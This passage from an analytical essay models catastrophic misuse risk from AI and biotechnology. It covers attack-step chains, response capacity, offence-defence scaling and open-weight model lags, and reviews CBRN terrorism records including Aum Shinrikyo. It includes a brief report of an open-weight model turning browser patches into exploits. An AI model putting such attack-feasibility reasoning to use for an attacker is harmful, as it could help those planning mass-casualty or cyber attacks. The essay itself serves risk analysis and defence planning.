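The last column of the table bears most directly on the elasticity. The same tenfold increase in weak actors multiplies the risk by 9.5 when there is one step and leaves it practically unchanged when there are ten. The elasticity goes from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the number of steps alone decides where it falls. A tool that removes steps is therefore doubly dangerous. Going from six steps to two raises the total number of successes 51-fold without adding a single person. It also raises the weak actors' share from 0.3% to 76%, so that from then on their number matters a great deal. (Newcomers can also add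 less risk because fewer of them try, which is part of the reason why Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, pairs an elevenfold rise in capable actors with only a sevenfold rise in the yearly probability of an epidemic.)

People who disagree about which actors to fear often disagree about how many hard steps will remain. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits. It predicts that most of the future risk will come from the many people and groups who would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. In a later article, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue for more attention to states and terrorist groups, which they say go "dangerously under-examined" while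 AI companies concentrate on a lone attacker. Mauroni quotes this passage approvingly in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Both views can be right in the model, for different values of N.

### When one step is much harder than the rest

In practice, some steps are harder than others. An actor with a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a 0.1% chance at the fifth has a 0.066% chance of completing all five. Making the four easy steps certain would raise that chance only to 0.1%, while making the hard step as easy as the others would raise it to 59%, a 900-fold increase. This is why Sandberg and Nelson find that the most difficult step is the main limit on actors. Years of progress on the other steps can leave the risk almost unchanged, and then a single advance on the hardest step can raise it suddenly.

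Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has such a step. He places it late in development, when the maker tests whether a newly designed agent would behave as intended outside the laboratory. He estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. In his view, the answer depends mostly on the surrounding world and very little on the agent itself, so nobody can calculate it from the design, and neither biotechnology nor AI makes the step much easier. Every change to the design also requires new tests, and each round has to wait for the results of the last.

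If Montague is right, only an actor with both harmful intent and large resources could succeed, so more lone individuals and small groups would add almost nothing to the risk. He thinks states mostly have easier ways to make war, so the remaining candidates are ideologically driven organisations big enough to fund the work but small enough to escape notice. He thinks governments should spend less effort restricting laboratory tools and more looking for the large programmes that the hard step requires.

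Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he reads as concluding that weak actors make up most of the danger. They conclude nearly the opposite for a chain with many steps, and say that weak actors become the main source of danger only as the number of steps falls. Their real disagreement with Montague is about the future, because if his hard step is permanent, weak actors will never become the main source of danger.

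How far a hard step protects against large numbers of weak actors depends on why it is hard. If the difficulty of a single step in the example rises from 10 to a million, a weak actor has a one-in-a-million chance of success and a strong one has a chance of one in 10,000. But there are 10,000 times as many weak actors, so they produce 100 times as many successes as the strong. Strong actors produce more successes only if a tenfold rise in power improves the odds more than a hundredfold. That is plausible if the step is hard because it costs a fortune, since an actor who can pay only half the price has no chance. It is less plausible if the step is hard because it takes luck, since everyone then has some small chance and the small chances add up. Montague has cost in mind, and he expects untested agents to fail almost always. He supports that with reasoning about how organisms spread and how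 engineers develop products, but his factor of tens of thousands to tens of millions is a judgement, not a measurement. His argument also covers only new designs. He accepts that known agents remain dangerous, though less so, because defenders already understand them.

Others would identify a different step as the hardest. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, stresses the gap between what AI can do on a computer test and what a person can do at the bench, where many small decisions never appear in written instructions. Forecasts depend on which step is hardest. A good enough AI assistant might one day talk a novice through laboratory work, which could remove that barrier within a few years, but a barrier caused by missing data about the outside world would remain.

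### When success at one step predicts success at the next

When an attack requires several steps, a small improvement at each one can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, took expert scores from an OpenAI exercise in which 100 people wrote answers to five planning tasks, half of them with the help of a chatbot. He used the scores as proxies for the probability of success at five steps, sampled them 10,000 times and multiplied. With an assumed 100,000 deaths from a successful attack, the expected number of deaths was 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. The chance of completing all five steps therefore rose from 0.5% to 1.7%, an increase that requires the typical step's probability to rise only from about 35% to 44%. These figures illustrate a method but are weak evidence about real attacks, because writing a good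 plan is much easier than carrying it out, and OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

Walsh warns that modeling a plot as a chain of steps can oversimplify, because some plots skip steps and because the probability of success and the size of the harm depend on each other. A more ambitious plan may be harder to carry out and may provoke a stronger response.

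The steps also depend on one another, because someone who manages one difficult technical task is more likely than average to manage the next. Suppose that people pass each of five steps 10% of the time on average. If everyone has the same 10% chance and the steps are independent, one person in 100,000 completes all five. If instead a tenth of the people have an 82% chance at each step and the rest have a 2% chance, the average at each step is still 10%, but 3.7% of people complete all five, which is 3,700 times as many. Anyone who measured the steps separately, on different volunteers, and multiplied the averages would estimate one in 100,000 in both cases.

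Sandberg and Nelson's model includes part of this effect, because a strong actor does better at every step. But among actors with the same power, the steps are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, so that whoever passed the first step passed them all, a chain of ten steps would offer no more protection than a single one. Weak actors in the earlier example would then produce 90,909 successes however long the chain was. A tool that could help equally with every step would make the steps more correlated, because success at all of them would depend on having access to the tool or knowing how to use it well.

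Repeated tries also make the chain easier to complete. An actor with a 10% chance of passing a step on any one try has a 65% chance of passing it within ten tries. With ten tries at each of five such steps, the actor has a 12% chance of completing the chain, compared with one in 100,000 with a single try at each. However, some dependence between steps helps the defender. A failed try uses up money and may alert the police, which makes every later step harder.

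Attackers can also choose between plans. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* criticised the US government's 2006 assessment, which used event trees (branching sequences of events with a probability at each branch). The committee judged event trees insufficient on their own for terrorism, because an intelligent adversary makes decisions to achieve a goal. A reactor valve's failure rate doesn't depend on what engineers expect, but an attacker who finds one step blocked can look for a plan without it. The hardest step of the easiest plan therefore limits the attacker. Making that step harder lowers the risk only until another plan becomes easier.

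### What society can absorb

So far, one success has been enough for a catastrophe. Many incidents are not catastrophic if they come singly, because hospitals, laboratories and emergency services can concentrate on each in turn. Suppose responders can handle two incidents a year and a third overwhelms them. If incidents are independent and λ is the expected number per year, the number in a given year follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of three or more is

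1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2)

| Expected incidents per year | Probability of at least one | Probability of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 63% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 86% | 32% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

When the expected number of attacks in a year, λ, doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the probability of three or more rises about 7.4-fold. When λ rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, the probability rises about 520-fold. For small λ the probability is close to λ³/6, so its elasticity with respect to λ is nearly 3. If each capable actor contributes equally to λ, the same elasticity applies to the number of actors. Adding actors makes each one more dangerous, even if none becomes more skilled or more willing to attack, because others are more likely to attack in the same year.

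A larger capacity lowers the risk but makes it grow proportionally faster as λ rises. If responders could handle five incidents a year, the probability of overwhelming them at λ = 0.1 would be about one in 800 million. Doubling λ would multiply that probability by 59. A society with a lot of spare capacity is very safe for a long time but can lose much of that safety over a few doublings of λ.

The calendar year is an arbitrary unit, since three incidents in one year may never overlap. It matters more whether a third begins while responders are still busy with two. If each incident occupies them for D years, this happens about λ³D²/2 times a year, as long as λD is small. At λ = 0.1, that is roughly once in 2,000 years if incidents last a year, and once in 290,000 years if they last a month. Halving the time it takes to deal with an incident cuts the frequency of overload to a quarter, as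 does reducing the number of incidents by 37%.

These results, including the steep rise in risk, assume many small, unconnected actors whose attacks are independent. If attacks instead always came in threes, with one organisation carrying out each set at once, the probability of overload at λ = 0.1 would be 3.3%, more than 200 times the figure in the table. Doubling λ would then only roughly double that probability. Coordination makes overload much more likely but lowers the elasticity to about 1, because a single actor can cross the threshold alone.

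Turchin, Green and Denkenberger (2017), in *Artificial Multipandemic as the Most Plausible and Dangerous Global Catastrophic Risk*, ask how many simultaneous pandemics it would take to wipe out a population of 10 billion. If each kills a person with probability P, independently of the others, M pandemics leave an expected 10 billion × (1 − P)^M survivors. With P = 0.5, it takes about 33 pandemics to reduce the expected number of survivors to one. Twenty would leave about 10,000 people, which they treat as the practical limit because survivors would be scattered and many would die in the ensuing chaos. At 90% mortality, seven pandemics would leave 1,000 people. A hundred pandemics with 1% mortality, the figure they assign to the 1918 pandemic, would still leave more than a third of the population alive.

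In this model, the risk of extinction has a threshold but the death toll does not. The first pandemic kills 5 billion people, the second 2.5 billion and the tenth about 10 million, so the toll rises more and more slowly. Extinction is practically impossible with ten pandemics but likely with thirty. Over the same increase in the number of attackers, the elasticity can therefore be below 1 for deaths and far above 1 for the risk of extinction.

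The equations leave out the limit on what responders can do, which appears only in a list of aggravating factors. Turchin and colleagues note that the West African Ebola epidemic ended after many organisations sent their best resources to one region, half a year late. Outbreaks that began in many places at once would have split those resources. Including this limit would change the shape of the model. Suppose responders could hold each of two pandemics to 1% mortality, but a third would make them lose control of all three, and each would then kill half of the population. Two pandemics would kill 2% of people, and three would kill 88%. Research on economic and social shocks gives similar but less precise results. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* reports a common finding that shocks which strike together multiply one another's effects and can bring irreversible change.

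The speed at which a technology spreads also matters. A pandemic lasts one to three years, so disasters from dangerous biotechnology would mostly come one at a time if it spread slowly, but would overlap if it spread as fast as computers did. Turchin and colleagues doubt that an early, smaller catastrophe would halt progress in time to prevent worse ones. An outbreak that doubles every month takes two and a half years to grow from one case to a billion, and it looks minor for most of that time. Other actors could release pathogens of their own before anyone took drastic measures. The paper also gives reasons for hope, above all that a first disaster would bring heavy investment in defence, making later ones milder. By analogy with the history of computer viruses, Turchin and colleagues thought a multipandemic was possible as early as 2025, though they cautioned that this was not a prediction,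 and none occurred that year.

### Telling a threshold from a steady rise

Steady exponential growth can look like a jump, because the latest doubling always adds more than all the earlier ones together. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, and a threshold shows up as a bend. Turchin and colleagues' history of computer viruses has such a bend. They describe roughly thousandfold growth per decade, or doubling every year, but their own figures are several tens of viruses in 1990, thousands in 1992 and 17 million in 2012. Even on a cautious reading, the number more than tripled each year from 1990 to 1992 and then grew by about 50% to 60% a year for two decades. That looks like a threshold around 1990, when cheap computers, shared disks and networks were spreading and antivirus software barely existed. Better counting may explain part of the bend.

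The step at which attempts fail is the most informative evidence about a threshold in skill. If weak actors keep failing at the same step, that step governs the risk, and progress on other steps should leave their overall success rate flat until that step gets easier. If they fail at many different steps, their success rate should rise gradually as each step gets easier. Tests on volunteers can help if the same people attempt every step. In the five-step example, an overall success rate of one in 100,000 would mean that the steps are independent, while 3.7% would mean that a capable minority passes them all. If those who come close to succeeding were increasingly individuals rather than well-funded organisations, that would suggest that fewer steps were still hard and that the number of weak actors had begun to matter.

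A limit on response capacity is harder to see coming, because the number of disasters is the last thing to change. In the table above, a rise in λ from 0.1 to 1 takes incidents from one a decade to one a year, which people would notice fairly soon. Years with an overload go from about one in 6,500 to one in 12. Even then, there is a 43% chance that a decade passes without an overload, so such a decade is weak evidence that capacity is sufficient. The time from report to resolution is a better warning sign. In the simplest queueing model, where a single team handles cases in turn, the average resolution time is twice its minimum when the team is busy half the time, and ten times its minimum when it is busy 90% of the time. Responders have spare capacity if resolution times stay the same as incidents multiply, but they are close to their limit if resolution times grow faster than the number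 of incidents.

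## Models of attack and defence as a capability spreads

Defence can reduce every factor that determines the harm from misuse, although the simplest models hold it constant as the number of capable actors grows. It can reduce the number of capable actors. Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, treats the number of actors who could end civilisation as a balance between offensive and defensive technology, so a vaccine that made one weapon useless would remove from the count everyone who had only that weapon. Defence can also make the remaining actors less likely to succeed, or limit the damage, so that an attack kills thousands instead of millions and leaves responders with capacity for the next one. Halving the number of actors, their probability of success and the deaths per successful attack would cut expected deaths to an eighth.

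A fixed defence lowers the hazard, but the hazard still grows in proportion to the number of actors. If the defence stops nine attacks in ten, the hazard falls to a tenth, but ten times as many actors still bring ten times the hazard. Growth is less than proportional (an elasticity below 1) only if defence improves as actors multiply, which depends on whether the spread of a technology strengthens defenders along with attackers. If an attack's chance of success fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of actors, a tenfold rise in actors would raise the hazard about threefold. If it fell in inverse proportion to the number itself, the hazard would stay the same.

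### When both sides invest more

Military analysts often describe the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. This assumes that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) drops that assumption. It treats the attacker's expected success as a function, F(A, D), of the attacker's and defender's investments, and examines how that success changes as both investments grow in a constant ratio.

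One of their models is an invasion across a front with ten possible points of attack. A unit is the largest number of troops that can usefully fight at one point. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it against a tenth of a unit, and their formula gives 0.8 units breaking through. With two or three units each, 1.2 break through. With four, 0.8 break through, and with five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than one.

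Their model of cyberattacks behaves in the same way. Attackers and defenders search a program for flaws that its developers don't yet know about, called zero-days. The program has N flaws. The attackers find A of them at random, and the defenders independently find D. The attackers are left with an expected

A × (1 − D/N)

flaws that the defenders have missed, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. In a program with ten flaws, equal effort leaves the attackers with 0.9 flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low investment, attackers gain from the gaps that defenders have left. At high investment, few gaps remain.

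Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it. Second, enough investment must allow full coverage of every point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker must be likely to find a poorly covered point. Fourth, the attacker must gain something from success at any one point, and the attack must fail if it succeeds at none.

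Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition of full coverage. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 70% of the time. Then 9% of the missiles get past, so nine get past in an attack of 100 and 90 in an attack of 1,000. More investment on both sides always helps the attacker, because interceptors would get in each other's way if the ship tried to surround itself with them. Defensive drones might do better, since they could hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it "plausible but far from certain" that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

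### From investment to the number of attackers

These models have one attacker and one defender, so applying them to a growing number of attackers requires more assumptions. The newcomers must attack, and each must add about as much effort as an existing attacker. It also matters whether attackers share what they find, because those who work alone will often find the same flaws. The most doubtful assumption is the constant ratio, which requires defensive effort to grow as fast as the number of attackers. A cheap tool could add many attackers without adding any defenders.

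Suppose a system has 100 holes. Anyone who searches for a year has a 1% chance of finding any given hole, independently of everyone else, and defenders close the ones they find. A hole is usable if at least one of n attackers has found it and none of m defenders has. The probability of this is 0.99^m × (1 − 0.99^n).

| Attackers | Expected usable holes with 100 defenders | Expected usable holes with one defender per attacker | Chance of at least one usable hole with one defender per attacker |
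|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 8.6 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 23 | 23 | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 35 | 4.7 | 99% |
| 500 | 36 | 0.7 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 37 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

If the number of defenders stays at 100, an increase from 100 to 1,000 attackers raises the number of usable holes only 1.6-fold, because attackers increasingly find holes that others already know. If the number of defenders also increases tenfold, the number of usable holes falls by a factor of more than 5,000. The elasticity is then negative, so the system becomes safer as the capability spreads.

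The last column is less encouraging because, if a single hole is enough for a catastrophe, defenders can remove most of the usable holes without lowering the risk much. Going from 100 people on each side to 300 removes four-fifths of the usable holes but leaves a 99% chance that at least one remains. The risk falls substantially only when hardly any holes are left.

Real software also keeps changing. If new holes keep appearing and the two sides are equally numerous and skilled, attackers will find half of them first, however many people search. Having more defenders shortens the time until one of them finds a hole that an attacker found first. At the rates in the example, that takes a year on average with 100 defenders and about five weeks with 1,000. The shorter delay does little to stop an attacker who needs only a day to do the damage. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated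 searching to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

Shared tools could also help defenders. If both sides search with similar software, they will tend to find the same flaws, which defenders can then fix. In the extreme case, where both sides find exactly the same flaws at the same time and defenders fix them at once, attackers have no flaws to exploit, no matter how many attackers there are.

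### Why having the same tools may not be enough

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have installed the fix, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an open-weight model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Some users don't install an update even after it arrives. If 1,000 organisations each have a 99% chance of installing a fix in time, about ten will remain exposed, and the chance that none will is 0.004%. An attacker who can use any of them will therefore almost certainly succeed, even though an attack on one particular organisation would probably fail.

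The benefits of defence are also shared, which weakens the incentive to pay for it. Suppose a repair to some widely used software costs $100,000 and is worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 firms. Together the firms would gain $1 million, but none would pay for the repair on its own. An attacker usually keeps the proceeds of an attack, so its incentive is not weakened in this way.

Some writers doubt that the spread of a new capability will upset the balance between attack and defence, because earlier technologies did not. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that attack and defence have both advanced enormously in biosecurity and cybersecurity, without attacks becoming more common relative to how much people use the technology. He adds that deaths from conflict show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects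 that such deaths don't measure the balance. The objection is sound, because deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight. For example, nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, yet no state has used one in war since 1945, which many people attribute to deterrence.

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* likens fears that the balance will be badly upset to the failed predictions that civilisation would collapse once oil production peaked. The comparison works if growing danger prompts more defensive effort, as high oil prices prompted new supply. That is plausible for crimes that begin small and become more common, but less so for a harm whose first instance could be a catastrophe, because defenders would have had no earlier losses to respond to.

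### Whether biological defence can keep up

Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that defence could remove the biological danger for long, though he calls them speculative. Each new kind of attack may need its own remedy. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. A remedy must also reach people before the disease takes hold. Unless they have been vaccinated in advance, someone has to detect the attack, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture and deliver a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses. Governments would have to make the right decisions quickly, and an attacker might target their ability to do so. Some attacks may have no remedy, and others could bring down a densely populated society by disrupting essential services, without killing a large share of its people.

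He also cites Cooper's argument, which is based on a theorem that no program can stop every possible piece of self-replicating software. If the theorem also applies to biology, no biological defence can be perfect, but one that stopped 99% of attacks would still cut the hazard a hundredfold.

Some defences work without anyone knowing what the agent is, which is the best reply to the argument about a million remedies. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who notes that she is not an expert in biosecurity, sketches possible measures including vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better systems for detecting outbreaks (Toner (2025), *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). Advocates of cleaner indoor air make the same case for ventilation and filters, which remove airborne pathogens of every kind.

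Such measures can help even if they are imperfect. Suppose each infected person would infect two others, and three independent measures each block 30% of transmission. About 34% of transmission remains, so each person infects about 0.7 others and the outbreak dies out. If each person would have infected five others, the same measures reduce that to about 1.7. The outbreak still grows, but more slowly, giving scientists more time to develop a vaccine. Early detection also gains time. If cases double every week, responders who discover an outbreak four weeks earlier face a sixteenth as many cases.

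The two sides disagree about how many points defenders have to cover. Sotos counts possible attacks, which may be too numerous for defenders ever to cover, while supporters of general measures count the few routes by which diseases spread. General measures can also tolerate gaps better than software can, because an outbreak dies out once the average infected person infects fewer than one other, even if some buildings have no filters. Deployment remains a problem, however, because a filter or mask helps only if it is in place when the outbreak begins, and refitting buildings or filling stockpiles takes years.

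Sotos concludes that civilisations should put defence first. He suggests comparing the time needed to build a defence with the time until the accumulated risk reaches 1%, which is about ten years in his example of 10,000 actors.

### The head start

Defenders have an advantage if they learn what a technology can do before most attackers can get it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why AI tends to give defenders this head start. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of training a model to a given standard. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As the cost falls, more actors can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and any given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). The developers with the largest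 budgets therefore stay ahead even as others match their earlier performance.

Dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of a few large developers and spread later. In the meantime, the leaders can use their better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink in fields with a performance ceiling, where further improvement makes little practical difference and followers catch up. The leaders could then still run more copies of their models, which helps if defence depends on how much searching is done. In other fields, a better model may not help enough. Pilz and colleagues give biotechnology as a likely case, because a remedy may be much harder to find than the agent it counters. The head start also shrinks if a leading developer publishes its model's parameters,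 because others can then use the model without paying to train it.

Toner calls the head start an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Defenders can lengthen it by delaying the wide release of a capability or by forecasting the capability sooner. Tests of whether AI models help people with dangerous tasks aid this forecasting. She warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, if several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much more dangerous.

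Suppose a defence takes 24 months to install and the head start lasts six months. When the head start ends, 1,000 actors gain the capability, and their number doubles every six months. Over the 18 months until the defence is installed, exposure totals about 5,000 actor-years, more than half of them in the last six months. Either lengthening the head start by six months or finishing the defence six months sooner would reduce the total to about 2,200. But if nobody builds the defence, a longer head start only postpones the exposure.

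### How long the head start is now

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost $77,000 in a year, $5,900 in two years and about $450 in three. The pace differs greatly between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

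If wealth follows the power law that Shovelain and Turchin assumed, a 13-fold fall in price multiplies the number of people who can afford a task by about 59. This estimate applies only to tasks for which the cost of AI is the main barrier. Once a task costs less than a laptop, further price cuts add few new actors. If an attack also requires a laboratory, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI makes the whole attack less than 13 times cheaper.

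The lag between closed and open-weight models is a more direct measure of the head start, because developers cannot recall a model once its parameters are public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a different index and found an average lag of four months in 2026.

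General indexes may understate the lag on particular skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model it tested matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

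None of these figures measures exactly when a capability reaches an ordinary attacker. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The lag also leaves out unreleased models. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That would give developers a longer head start, but outside defenders would benefit only if the developers warned them or gave them access. For most defenders, the head start is between three months and a year.

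### Restricting access or building resilience

Toner accepts that delaying the spread of dangerous AI is useful but argues against trying to prevent it indefinitely. A policy can target either the most advanced models or a fixed level of capability. Export controls on chips can limit who builds the largest computing clusters, so they suit policies aimed at the most advanced models. Preventing misuse requires targeting a fixed level, because a model that can help attack a power grid remains dangerous after better ones appear. As that level becomes cheaper to reach, the authorities have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

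*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that restrictions become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The first problem is another instance of the unilateralist's curse, since a single developer can release a dangerous model that all the others hold back. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even nuclear nonproliferation, which could rely on control of enriched uranium, required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Published AI models have no comparable physical bottleneck.

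The case for restriction is strongest where no adequate defence exists. Resilience can't protect anyone from an attack that defenders don't know how to stop, so a delay may be worthwhile even if it has serious drawbacks. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may need to limit the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers, and advise them to prepare the means in advance. Restrictions can also act on steps of the risk chain other than access to the AI model. Controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, could stop an attacker who has all the necessary knowledge. Toner lists such screening among her measures for resilience, so restriction and resilience overlap. She also supports keeping the most advanced models private for months or years.

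People also disagree about how much harm follows when a restriction fails. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that the consequences could be severe if the abilities of its model Claude Mythos spread beyond responsible users. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) argued that even an accidental release of the model's parameters would have accelerated existing cyber risks without causing a sudden jump. He admitted he was nervous about that judgement, which he made only weeks after an open-weight model had reached a similar level.

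The better policy probably differs between fields, because defences take different amounts of time to install. Developers can write and distribute an urgent software fix within days or weeks, so a head start of a few months is useful if organisations install the fixes. Testing a new vaccine or improving the air in a country's buildings usually takes much longer than the present head start. Biology therefore needs both policies more than software does, with restrictions to gain time and enough investment in defence to make the delay worthwhile.

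## Records of attempted mass killing by individuals and groups

The value of a defence depends on how often people attack, which the models so far have taken as given. The most direct evidence comes from past attempts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty CBRN attack within five or ten years. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. Taken literally, that forecast came true when al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of chemical attacks in 2007. But all the ideologically motivated CBRN attacks on record since 1990 have killed only hundreds of people in total.

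### From plot to harm

START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, keeps a public database of ideologically motivated CBRN violence by groups and individuals, including plots that never became attacks. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024. The count is still current, since START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists the last update as 31 December 2024.

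| Stage | Events | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|
| All plots, acquisitions and attacks | 593 | 100% |
| Attacks or attempted attacks | 284 | 48% |
| Attacks with known injuries | 159 | 27% |
| Attacks with known deaths | 65 | 11% |

About 23% of the attacks killed someone. Binder gives 31.3%, which doesn't match the counts. Public sources give no reliable death toll for another 28 attacks. The known deaths total 546 over 35 years, or about 16 a year.

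In a slightly earlier version of the database, Righetti found that 263 of 581 attempts to acquire a CBRN weapon (45%) succeeded. The success rate was 26% for individuals, 20% for biological agents, and 21% (10 of 48) for individuals seeking biological agents. The attacks and attempted attacks in the table outnumber the acquisitions, so some people evidently tried to attack without ever having a working weapon.

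We can infer little about pandemics from the figure of 10 in 48. Only 13 of the 48 cases involved anything other than toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms and can't spread from person to person. Righetti also suspects that the database misses many failures, because successes are easier to notice. On the other hand, some of the people in the database wanted closely monitored materials, which are harder to get than ordinary biological equipment.

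Actual biological attacks are rarer still, at 28 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins. Even if all 28 had been serious attempts at a catastrophe, their failure would be compatible with a chance of success of up to about 10% per attempt. But many of the attackers chose weapons that could never have killed on that scale, so we can infer little from the record about the chance that a serious attempt would succeed.

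Leaving out crimes without an ideological motive is also misleading. START's separate database of individual perpetrators includes 12 people who each killed at least five others while acting alone. They killed 203 people in total, all for criminal reasons, and Binder found evidence of an advanced education for only one of them. Killing several people with a CBRN weapon evidently doesn't require much schooling, but sophisticated biological work does. Binder found such work only in criminal cases that involved insiders.

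### A rich cult and a suspected insider

Aum Shinrikyo had more money than almost any other violent group that has sought weapons of mass destruction. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on these weapons, out of a fortune of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. According to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, the group released its nerve agent three times within a year. In March 1994 it tried to assassinate the leader of a rival sect, but the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. In June it killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto. Its attack in Tokyo in March 1995 killed 13 and injured more than 5,500. Dividing the whole weapons budget by these 20 deaths gives about $3 million per death.

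Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed completely. Bleek calls the effort the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme discovered so far, and finds that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult (*CNS Issue Brief*). Much of what outsiders know about it comes from a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary. His team interviewed leading members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Danzig concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

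Aum's attempts were not independent of one another, because the same people made them with the same gaps in their knowledge, so persistence helped the cult less than it otherwise would have. More money would have paid for more attempts but would not necessarily have improved the chance of success at each one, and a tool that corrected the cult's mistakes might have helped it more than another $60 million.

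In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to the news media and the US Congress. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The US Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, so no court tested the evidence. The council's independent review found that the science alone did not establish where the spores came from, and it took no position on his guilt (National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*).

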